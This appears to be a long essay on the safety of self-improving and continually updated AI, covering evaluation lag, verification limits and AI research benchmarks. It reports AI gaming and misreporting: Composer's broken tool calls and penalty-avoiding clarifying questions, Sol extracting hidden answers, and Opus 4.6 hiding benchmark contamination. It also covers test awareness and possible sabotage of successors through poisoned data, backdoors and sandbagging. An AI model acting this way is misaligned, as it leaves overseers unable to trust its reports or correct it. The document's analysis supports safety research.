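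Cursor is doing what browser developers do, only much faster, and by its own measures this works. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward both times.

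Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for faults that annoy users, but a gradual loss of refusals might please them and so produce no bug report. Cursor's engineers also cannot tell from the altered weights which behaviours changed, whereas browser engineers can read exactly which lines of code changed between releases.

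A developer can delete a bad stored memory, but that may not remove the behavior it led to. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a case in which a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, saves it as a reusable skill and gets high scores with it. Developers then train a model on records of the agent's work, and the model learns the same shortcut, so deleting the saved skill no longer removes it.

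### A claim of inability expires

CodeBot passed partly because it could give only limited help with known vulnerabilities. An approval like this depends on a weakness that developers are often trying to remove, at least indirectly, because a model that is better at fixing security flaws will usually be better at finding them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job therefore rested mainly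 on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, which covers anything from no risk to nearly even odds. Five people initially answered something else. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 of the 16 respondents had given the lowest answer, and one had never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

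Even a perfect survey would have covered only those three months. By August, according to a news story on Webull, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident, because its most concrete task-based tests were starting to saturate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

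A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous capabilities. Once a model passes those tests, the developer needs a different argument, based on safeguards or on evidence about what the model tends to do. That argument usually takes longer to produce than a new test score.

### The system helps to make its successor

Suppose CodeBot's developers ask it to write the security tests for CodeBot 2. If CodeBot fails to recognise some type of insecure code, it will write no tests for that type. CodeBot 2, which learned partly from CodeBot's output, will probably have the same gap and pass. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes how this can get worse over time. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs that the previous evaluator selected, each round can reinforce the blind spots of the last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in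 the Era of Large Models* cites work in which the scores used to decide whether to accept an update rose while externally measured correctness fell.

Old results can also affect development after they stop being valid. Some self-improving agents keep an archive of earlier programs and build on the highest-scoring ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes cases in which new tests exposed a failure, but the agent could still favour the faulty program over a correct repair because of the scores already in the archive.

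None of this requires a system to have bad intentions, although developers also plan for systems that do. In its February report, Anthropic listed several ways a model might interfere with later models, including poisoning their training data, planting backdoors in code to help them, and deliberately underperforming on safety research. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that models in experimental scenarios mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The researchers constructed these scenarios, so the results show that models can behave this way but give little idea of how often they would in ordinary work.

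Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may well find errors that people missed, but it is a weak second opinion because the reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the systems being assessed.

### The next version arrives before the assessment is finished

Companies can assess each successor separately. They already do this, and it largely works for planned releases, but a newer model can appear before the review of the last one is published. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April. When METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, it had to specify that the review did not apply to Mythos Preview.

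Lighter reviews are also slow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August report, and it came out about three months after the date that the report covers. Drafting and the developer's checks before publication account for part of such delays, so the company's private view may be more current than the published one, which everyone else depends on.

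When AI progress speeds up, a review of the same length falls further behind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. At double speed, a nine-week review falls as far behind as an 18-week review used to.

Frequent small updates are a harder case. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At one update every five hours, Cursor's Composer could go through more than 400 versions in three months. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint of an earlier model, Tab, and collect data for the next training step. Developers can't write a 186-page report for every version at this pace, so they will have to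 rely mostly on automated tests, which are quick enough to keep up but also the most likely to miss a failure that nobody anticipated.

Assessors could also study the record of how agents built the successor, but it may be far too long to read in full. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calculates that 10,000 agents each producing 1,000 tokens a second would generate roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much. People can sample the record or have software summarise it, but the assessment then depends on whether the sample or summary includes the part that matters.

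### Capability research speeds up more than safety research

Even if every version were assessed promptly, the assessments would get weaker if testing methods improved more slowly than the systems. Lermen expects automation to cause this. Capability research has clear scores for an agent to work towards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, mostly lacks such scores, because qualities like honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and harder to grade. Some of its questions are conceptual, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

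Suppose automation makes capability research three times as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. After a year, capability research has made three years' worth of progress at the old pace and safety research a year and a half's worth, so safety research is a year and a half further behind despite having sped up.

Lermen adds that a model can't fake high performance on a capability test, but that it can behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. In about 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation, but probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed that signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

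The claim about capability scores is too strong, because Composer's broken tool calls improved its measured reward without improving its work. A more accurate claim is that false gains in capability tend to become apparent when someone tries to use the system, while a concealed tendency to deceive may not. The evidence on test recognition is also mixed. Lermen cites one study in which reasoning models behaved less safely when they seemed to be in a test, and another from Google DeepMind that found no concerning level of stealth in 2025 models.

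The gap probably varies a good deal within safety research. Measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is mostly engineering with a clear result, so automation should speed it up much like other engineering. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also has some benchmarks. The gap is likely to be widest in judging what a system would do when it believes nobody is watching, which is the evidence developers need once they can no longer claim that the system is unable to cause harm. Lermen does not measure how fast either kind of research is speeding up, so the size of the gap is unknown.

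### How long a safety property lasts

Suppose, for illustration, that each update to CodeBot has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, such as refusing to write malware, and that the updates are independent. The chance that the property survives n updates is 0.99^n, which is about 50% for 69 updates. At one update every five hours, 69 updates take about two weeks. A risk that looks negligible for one update can therefore become large over many.

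Suppose the developers re-test after every update, catch nine failures in ten and withdraw the versions that fail. The chance of an undetected failure drops from 1% to 0.1% per update, and the chance of getting through 69 updates without one rises to 0.999^69, or about 93%. Over three months, or roughly 430 updates, that chance is about 1% without re-testing and 65% with it.

The 93% figure is based on the assumption that the test is equally likely to catch any failure. If CodeBot or a similar model wrote the test, it will miss some of the same failures that CodeBot misses. Suppose half of all failures are of this kind and the test still catches nine in ten of the others. The chance of an undetected failure is then 0.55% per update, and the chance of survival drops to 68%.

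| Testing after each update | Undetected failures per update | Chance of surviving 69 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% |
| One test that catches 9 in 10 failures | 0.1% | 93% |
| Two such tests with independent errors | 0.01% | 99% |
| One test, with half of all failures in a blind spot | 0.55% | 68% |
| Two tests with the same blind spot | 0.505% | 71% |

A second test with independent errors removes most of the remaining risk, while one with the same blind spot raises the chance of survival only from 68.3% to 70.5%. The developers may not know which kind they have, because they can only estimate that a test catches nine failures in ten by trying it on failures they already know about, which are by definition outside the blind spot.

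Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, generalizes this arithmetic. Let δₙ be the chance that a safety check lets an unsafe change through at step n. The chance that none ever gets through is the product of all the terms (1 − δₙ), which stays above zero only if the δₙ add up to a finite total. A constant rate fails this condition, however small it is. A rate of 1% divided by n² meets it and leaves about a 98% chance that nothing unsafe ever gets through, but it requires the chance of letting an unsafe change through to fall to about two in a million by the 69th update. Whether any check can become that strict without blocking most useful updates depends on what people can prove, or statistically guarantee, about programs that change themselves.

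Real updates are unlikely to be independent, which can raise or lower the chance that refusals survive. If the same training recipe either preserves refusals every time or destroys them at the first update, a 1% failure rate leaves a 99% chance that they survive all 69 updates. But if users keep rewarding fewer refusals, each update starts with a model that refuses less, and the failure rate rises. Updates that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. One might let CodeBot read a password file to fix login errors, and another might let it send error logs to an outside service, so that together they could leak passwords.

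The arithmetic also counts only losses, although updates may improve safety. If each update also has a 5% chance of restoring a property that CodeBot has lost, the chance that CodeBot has the property after 69 updates is about 84%, even with no re-testing. In AISI's safety tests, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. Estimates of risk can also rise, as when Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

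Even if the system improved, the old approval would not cover the new version, because people would need new evidence to know that it had improved. A one-time approval therefore lapses when the system changes in ways that could matter. The changed system may still be safe, and developers can assess it by testing each version afresh, monitoring it in use, or showing that a particular change leaves the earlier reasoning intact, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.1.

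## What can be proved about programs that rewrite themselves

A correct proof that an update preserves a safety property has no failure rate, so the risk of error would not accumulate over successive updates as it does with repeated testing. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no single method can supply such proofs for every program. Proofs are still possible for many particular programs, and the rest have to rely on statistical guarantees.

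### Rice's theorem

Suppose a company wants a checker that correctly determines, for any program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. An engineer could use this checker to find out whether any program P ever finishes. She writes a new program that runs P in a sandbox, where it can't touch the files, and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them if and only if P finishes, so the checker's answer also shows whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

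In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended the argument to every property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to automated gates, which accept or reject proposed updates. The paper constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision must therefore either accept some update that is not an improvement or reject one that is. Random choices inside the gate don't help. The theorem covers only fully automated gates, not those that consult a person.

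Particular programs can still be verified despite Rice's theorem. A program that prints "hello" and stops clearly deletes nothing, and engineers have formally verified compilers and the core of an operating system. A checker can also avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting every program whose safety it can't establish, including some harmless ones.

Time limits help too. A gate that runs each candidate on a finite list for at most T steps can always find an improvement, as measured within those steps, if the list contains one. The contrary update no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

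But the gate then guarantees only the score it measures. In an example from Moser and colleagues, worked out here for ten tasks, the first version solves all ten but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update raises the score by making one task fast enough, but breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. They suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

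### Why rewriting adds no new impossibility

A program that rewrites itself still needs an interpreter, the software or hardware that reads its instructions from memory and executes them. When an instruction overwrites other instructions, memory changes but the interpreter doesn't. The interpreter and the initial contents of memory therefore make up one fixed program, which treats the rewritten versions as data. Rice's theorem already applies to fixed programs, so self-rewriting doesn't make any additional questions undecidable.

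A verifier can examine every instruction that a fixed program will ever run, but the later code of a program that rewrites itself depends on future data. CodeBot, the imaginary assistant that keeps learning after release, will behave differently in six months depending on which suggestions programmers accept before then. A proof made today would have to cover every possible sequence of their reactions and every version of CodeBot that could result.

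Proving that a property holds for every future version of a program is feasible when the property depends on something that updates can't change. If every version of CodeBot runs in a sandbox with no network connection, and no version can alter the sandbox, then no future version can send passwords over the network, whatever it is like otherwise. Proving that every future version will write secure code is much harder, because that depends on the part of CodeBot that updates change.

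### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) has an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the resources that computation uses and what is known about the environment. They also define a utility function, which assigns a value to possible futures.

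The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement, the "target theorem":

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the current program running

While the current program runs, it keeps searching for rewrites. The machine therefore has to prove that switching to a rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a better one, not just that the new code is better than the current code.

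This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain now if the axioms imply that waiting would be worth more. "Globally optimal" is relative to the axioms and the utility function, so if the utility function leaves out safety, an optimal rewrite may be unsafe. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can justify.

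Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. The machine can prove the change is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly.

For a coding assistant, the axioms would have to describe how programmers, attackers and the internet behave, and nobody knows how to write such axioms. Schmidhuber allows them to be probabilistic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the assumed probabilities are arbitrary, and that a proof about the environment is therefore no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also say that the practical difficulty is obtaining a model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems.

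The search also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. If the right proof-generating program is 20 instructions long, with ten options for each instruction, the search could still take about 10^20 times as long under the guarantee as running that program once. Better theorem provers could shorten the search, but they wouldn't add the missing axioms.

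Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, the machine would miss some real improvements. Replacing a program that runs forever with one that answers correctly is an improvement, but proving it requires proving that the old program runs forever. No consistent set of axioms can prove this for every such program. Moser and colleagues conclude that any check that relies on proofs misses infinitely many improvements. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrite themselves, but they test changes instead of requiring proof.

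### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules that includes arithmetic. Before it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, it has to prove that any action T proves safe really is safe. The agent already relies on this assumption whenever it acts.

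The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a sufficiently strong proof system T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes from this that a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

For the proof, assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then X".

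1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because T can check its own proofs. Putting the two together, T proves X.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves X".
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then X", which is L.
4. Since T proves L, it proves X by step 1.

Now let X be "deleting all the backups is safe". Suppose the parent could prove in T that any action T proves safe is safe. Then T would prove that if T proves X, X is true, and by Löb's theorem T would prove X. The same argument works for every other action. A theory that proves every action safe is useless as a safety check, so with any useful theory the parent can't give its successor this general approval.

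Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew this conclusion in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their important properties. The parent can still check an individual proof that the successor hands over, but it builds the successor to act on proofs it hasn't seen, and for those it needs the general approval. Failing to get that approval doesn't show that the successor is unsafe. A Gödel machine can have the same difficulty when a rewrite replaces its proof searcher with one that will act on new proofs from the same axioms.

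The simplest way around this obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. A program whose theory can prove T sound can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can only approve one that uses an even weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than its parent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which no agent's deductive power falls below a chosen level, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains. A related technique, parametric polymorphism, has each agent reason about a number κ (kappa) whose value it never learns. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve another like itself. The results cover agents that pursue a fixed goal or improve on a fallback plan. Finding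 the best available action is a harder problem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The restriction resembles the sandbox that made CodeBot's passwords easy to protect, but it also prevents the protected part from improving, which is a drawback if that part becomes the bottleneck.

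Another option is to weaken the logic. Löb's theorem needs only a few conditions. One of them, used in step 1, is that a system that proves something can also prove that it has proved it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions, and it constructs two logics that avoid the obstacle. Any logic that avoids it must give up some natural-looking step in the proof above.

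Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle altogether, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, but he didn't show that trust would be preserved. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Reasoning with probabilities gives up certainty, though, because a parent can expect its successor to do well and still be wrong.

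These results rule out certifying a successor simply because it will reason by the same rules as its parent. They don't directly apply to how companies approve models today, since companies don't require a proof of safety from either the model or its parent.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

Testing requires only a fair sample of the situations that matter, not axioms about the whole world. Suppose testers give a new version of CodeBot 3,000 fresh requests, drawn at random from the kind it will receive, and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

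At that confidence level, a version that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. Across 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

To keep the total at 5% over endless updates, testers can give update n an error share of

0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

These shares add up to exactly 0.05, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6. Wu and colleagues used this schedule in the original version of their method. The number of clean tests needed is the m for which 0.999^m equals the error share.

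| Update | Error share | Clean tests needed | Chance that a version failing 0.01% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 33 | 3,500 | 71% |
| 10th | 1 in 3,300 | 8,100 | 45% |
| 100th | 1 in 330,000 | 12,700 | 28% |
| 430th | 1 in 6.1 million | 15,600 | 21% |

The number of tests needed per update grows slowly, because every thousand extra clean tests cuts the chance of a lucky pass by almost two-thirds. A schedule that halves the error share at each update would also keep the total within 5%, but update 430 would need about 300,000 tests. Under the table's schedule, all 430 updates would need about 5.9 million tests in total and would take about three months at the pace of Cursor's Composer. That is feasible for automated tests of short tasks, but not for tests that take an agent a day.

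As the last column shows, a version that fails 0.01% of the time would probably be rejected at the 430th update, even though it is ten times better than the standard requires, because one failure among 15,600 tests is enough. Testers can run still more tests and tolerate a few failures, but they can't keep the number of tests fixed, because with a limit of 3,500 tests per version, only the first update could qualify.

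The 5% total doesn't require the updates to be independent. Wu and colleagues prove their version of the result for updates that depend on earlier outcomes, provided each test is valid given everything that came before. The testers must finalize the new version before they draw its tests, and count rejected versions as well as accepted ones. The system must be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of error already used.

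### Strict gates and useful updates

In a numerical experiment by Wu and colleagues, a gate using eight quick comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Their stricter gate accepted none in 2,000 runs and ended with slightly better performance, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate with a 5% error level for each update and no overall limit also made no errors in that experiment, and it needed fewer comparisons than the stricter one. The overall limit protects against long runs of bad luck, which may not occur in a short experiment.

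Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that strict limits on error could stop improvement almost completely. They let agents revise their own scaffolds for 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks, with 200 validation examples for each dataset. When a gate accepted any update with a higher score, on average about 46% of the accepted updates were not improvements. Two other gates limited the chance of even one error over the whole run. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

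Gao and colleagues' own gate limits the expected proportion of bad updates among those accepted. Only about 3% of the updates it accepted were not improvements, and its average final gain was slightly higher than that of the gate that accepted any higher score. But its formal guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to lower performance by ten percentage points or more. That may be tolerable for performance on trivia questions, but not for a property such as refusing to write malware, where a single bad update can be enough to cause harm.

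Scrivens formulated the condition that error rates must add up to a finite total. He finds a similar conflict for gates that classify updates by features that safe and unsafe updates share. If the permitted error rate falls as 1/n², the expected number of good updates such a gate accepts is finite. In one of his calculations, a classifier whose error rates add up to at most 1 accepts at most 87 good updates out of a million, while a proof-based gate accepts about 500,000.

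The proof-based gate starts from weights known to be safe by some margin. If behaviour can change by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, then any update smaller than the margin divided by L must also be safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, and the gate accepted 35% of safe updates and no unsafe ones. That test changed only 147,456 parameters and relied on an estimated L. With a proven L, he could handle at most 17,408. The method also needs a precise definition of "safe", which is easier to write for a robot avoiding obstacles than for a model that should be honest.

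### When the guarantee fails

A statistical guarantee covers only situations like those in the tests. Suppose CodeBot fails on 20% of requests about an obscure programming language, and these requests make up 1% of real use but none of the tests. CodeBot's true failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the certified limit, and a million more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, 3,000 rewordings of ten requests provide little more evidence than the ten requests alone. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) applies the same caution to repeated verdicts from AI judges whose errors are correlated.

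The guarantee doesn't hold at all for a system that behaves differently when tested. If CodeBot recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it will pass whatever the sample size or error share. Testers can't dismiss this possibility, because Anthropic's probes detected test awareness in Mythos Preview.

A low failure rate may also be too high. At a million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means a thousand failures a day. That is acceptable if the failures are clumsy code, but not if they are working malware.

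### Bounds on drift

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (March 2026) present a framework that limits drift rather than failure rates. They had a small language model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. They measured how far the answers moved from the originals in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution, and combined these measurements into an index from 0 to 1. A value above 0.44 was meant to stop the process.

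Their main bound on expected drift after C cycles is

starting drift + L × (μC + a term that grows like σ√C)

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle, σ measures how much the gains vary, and L limits how much drift can accompany a given change in quality. The error-share schedule keeps the total chance of a mistake at 5% however many updates there are, while this bound rises with every cycle. If quality keeps improving, it eventually exceeds any threshold.

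The square-root term is also too small. The derivation adds up the sizes of the quality changes, so gains and losses don't cancel. If quality changes by a typical 0.05 per cycle with no average gain, the expected sum after 100 cycles is about 4, whereas square-root growth would give 0.5. With L = 1, the corrected bound is useless for an index that can't exceed 1.

Sahoo and colleagues also derive a case in which drift levels off at Lμ/(1 − L). This requires existing drift to shrink by a factor L < 1 in every cycle, which they assume but don't demonstrate.

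A more basic difficulty is the assumption that drift can't change unless quality does. An update that removes CodeBot's refusals but leaves its coding score unchanged would violate this assumption, and that is the kind of change a safety assessment most needs to catch. The experiments also show that a system can have low drift and still behave badly. On questions that tested truthfulness, the average index was 0.35, well below the threshold, but Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their rules, including 91 fabrications. They acknowledge that the index measures distance from the original model, which may itself be misaligned, and that a system designed to evade drift detection might succeed.

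## Tests of AI systems on AI research

Limits on error and drift matter only if AI systems can do enough research to produce successors. Since 2024, researchers have tested this ability by giving agents research tasks and comparing their results with human work. The growth models also depend on which research tasks AI can do, because the tasks it can't do limit the speed of self-improvement.

### RE-Bench and the value of extra time

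RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a program that runs on AI chips or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks.

With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents tried ideas far faster than people but gained much less from extra time.

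METR set the goal of every task and supplied the scoring, so RE-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can choose a goal worth pursuing. Its tasks also had to fit into a working day. METR later added them to a larger collection of mostly software tasks, which it uses to calculate the time horizon.

### How METR calculates the time horizon

People attempt each task first, with extra pay for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the rate is 50%.

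A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may need much less time. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period. Recent growth has been faster. On the previous version of the task collection, the doubling time was 165 days for models from 2023 onwards. The increase from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 amounts to one doubling roughly every four months.

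By June 2026, METR could no longer get a usable estimate of the time horizon of one of the leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal method, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

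METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The collection already had too few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to complete each one to establish how long it takes, which can be a month.

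### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of building a successor. It tested whether agents can do post-training unaided. Post-training turns a base model, which has been through its main training run, into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end AI chip. It had to find data, write the training code and submit an improved model. The study covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, and compared the agents' models with the official versions post-trained by each model's developer.

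In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It found a dataset online and wrote a filter to keep the benchmark's problems out of the training data. Its first training run was far too long and hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, found a missing file, and finished with a second round of training on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, at a cost of $4.62 in fees.

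The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Because of how the averages are weighted, they also give the mean share of that gap that Opus 4.6 closed, 36%. The individual results behind this mean varied widely.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | After Opus 4.6's training | Official version | Share of gap closed |
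|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate science questions | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Medical dialogue | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

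On four of the seven benchmarks, putting a few solved examples in the base model's prompt worked at least as well as having Opus 4.6 train the model. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, so the first gains are easy. The science questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%, so a model can close 61% of the gap on them while barely improving at science.

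Agents did beat the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant that also had to converse, reason and behave safely, while the agent could improve one score at the expense of everything else.

In PostTrainBench, almost every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and spent its effort on data and settings. Only the agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. The agents used standard methods competently, but none found a new one, which the benchmark would have rewarded.

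Cheating was common here too. Rank and colleagues had an AI judge check each run, and they gave flagged runs the base model's score. In the later, larger round of tests, the judge raised 23 flags across five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Opus 4.6 copied benchmark problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, making the copying harder to spot. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's service to generate data, but it used the service for that about four and a half hours later, after several failures. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's working memory.

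They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, but the evidence is thin, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations. Capability was rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score about half a year later.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI runs tests of this kind on its own research. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 describes five:

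- **Research debugging:** find the cause of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which experienced researchers took hours or days to fix.
- **Kernels:** write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips.
- **NanoGPT:** shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** do a reduced version of PostTrainBench in five hours instead of ten.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** solve 72 data-science competition problems. OpenAI ranks the answers against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing time, rather than against human competitors.

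OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also gives a combined score, the "RSI Index", of 41.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 68.3% | Solving every bug |
| Kernels | 29.3% | 61.1% | Top marks for correct, fast code |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 9.69% | Training in no time at all |
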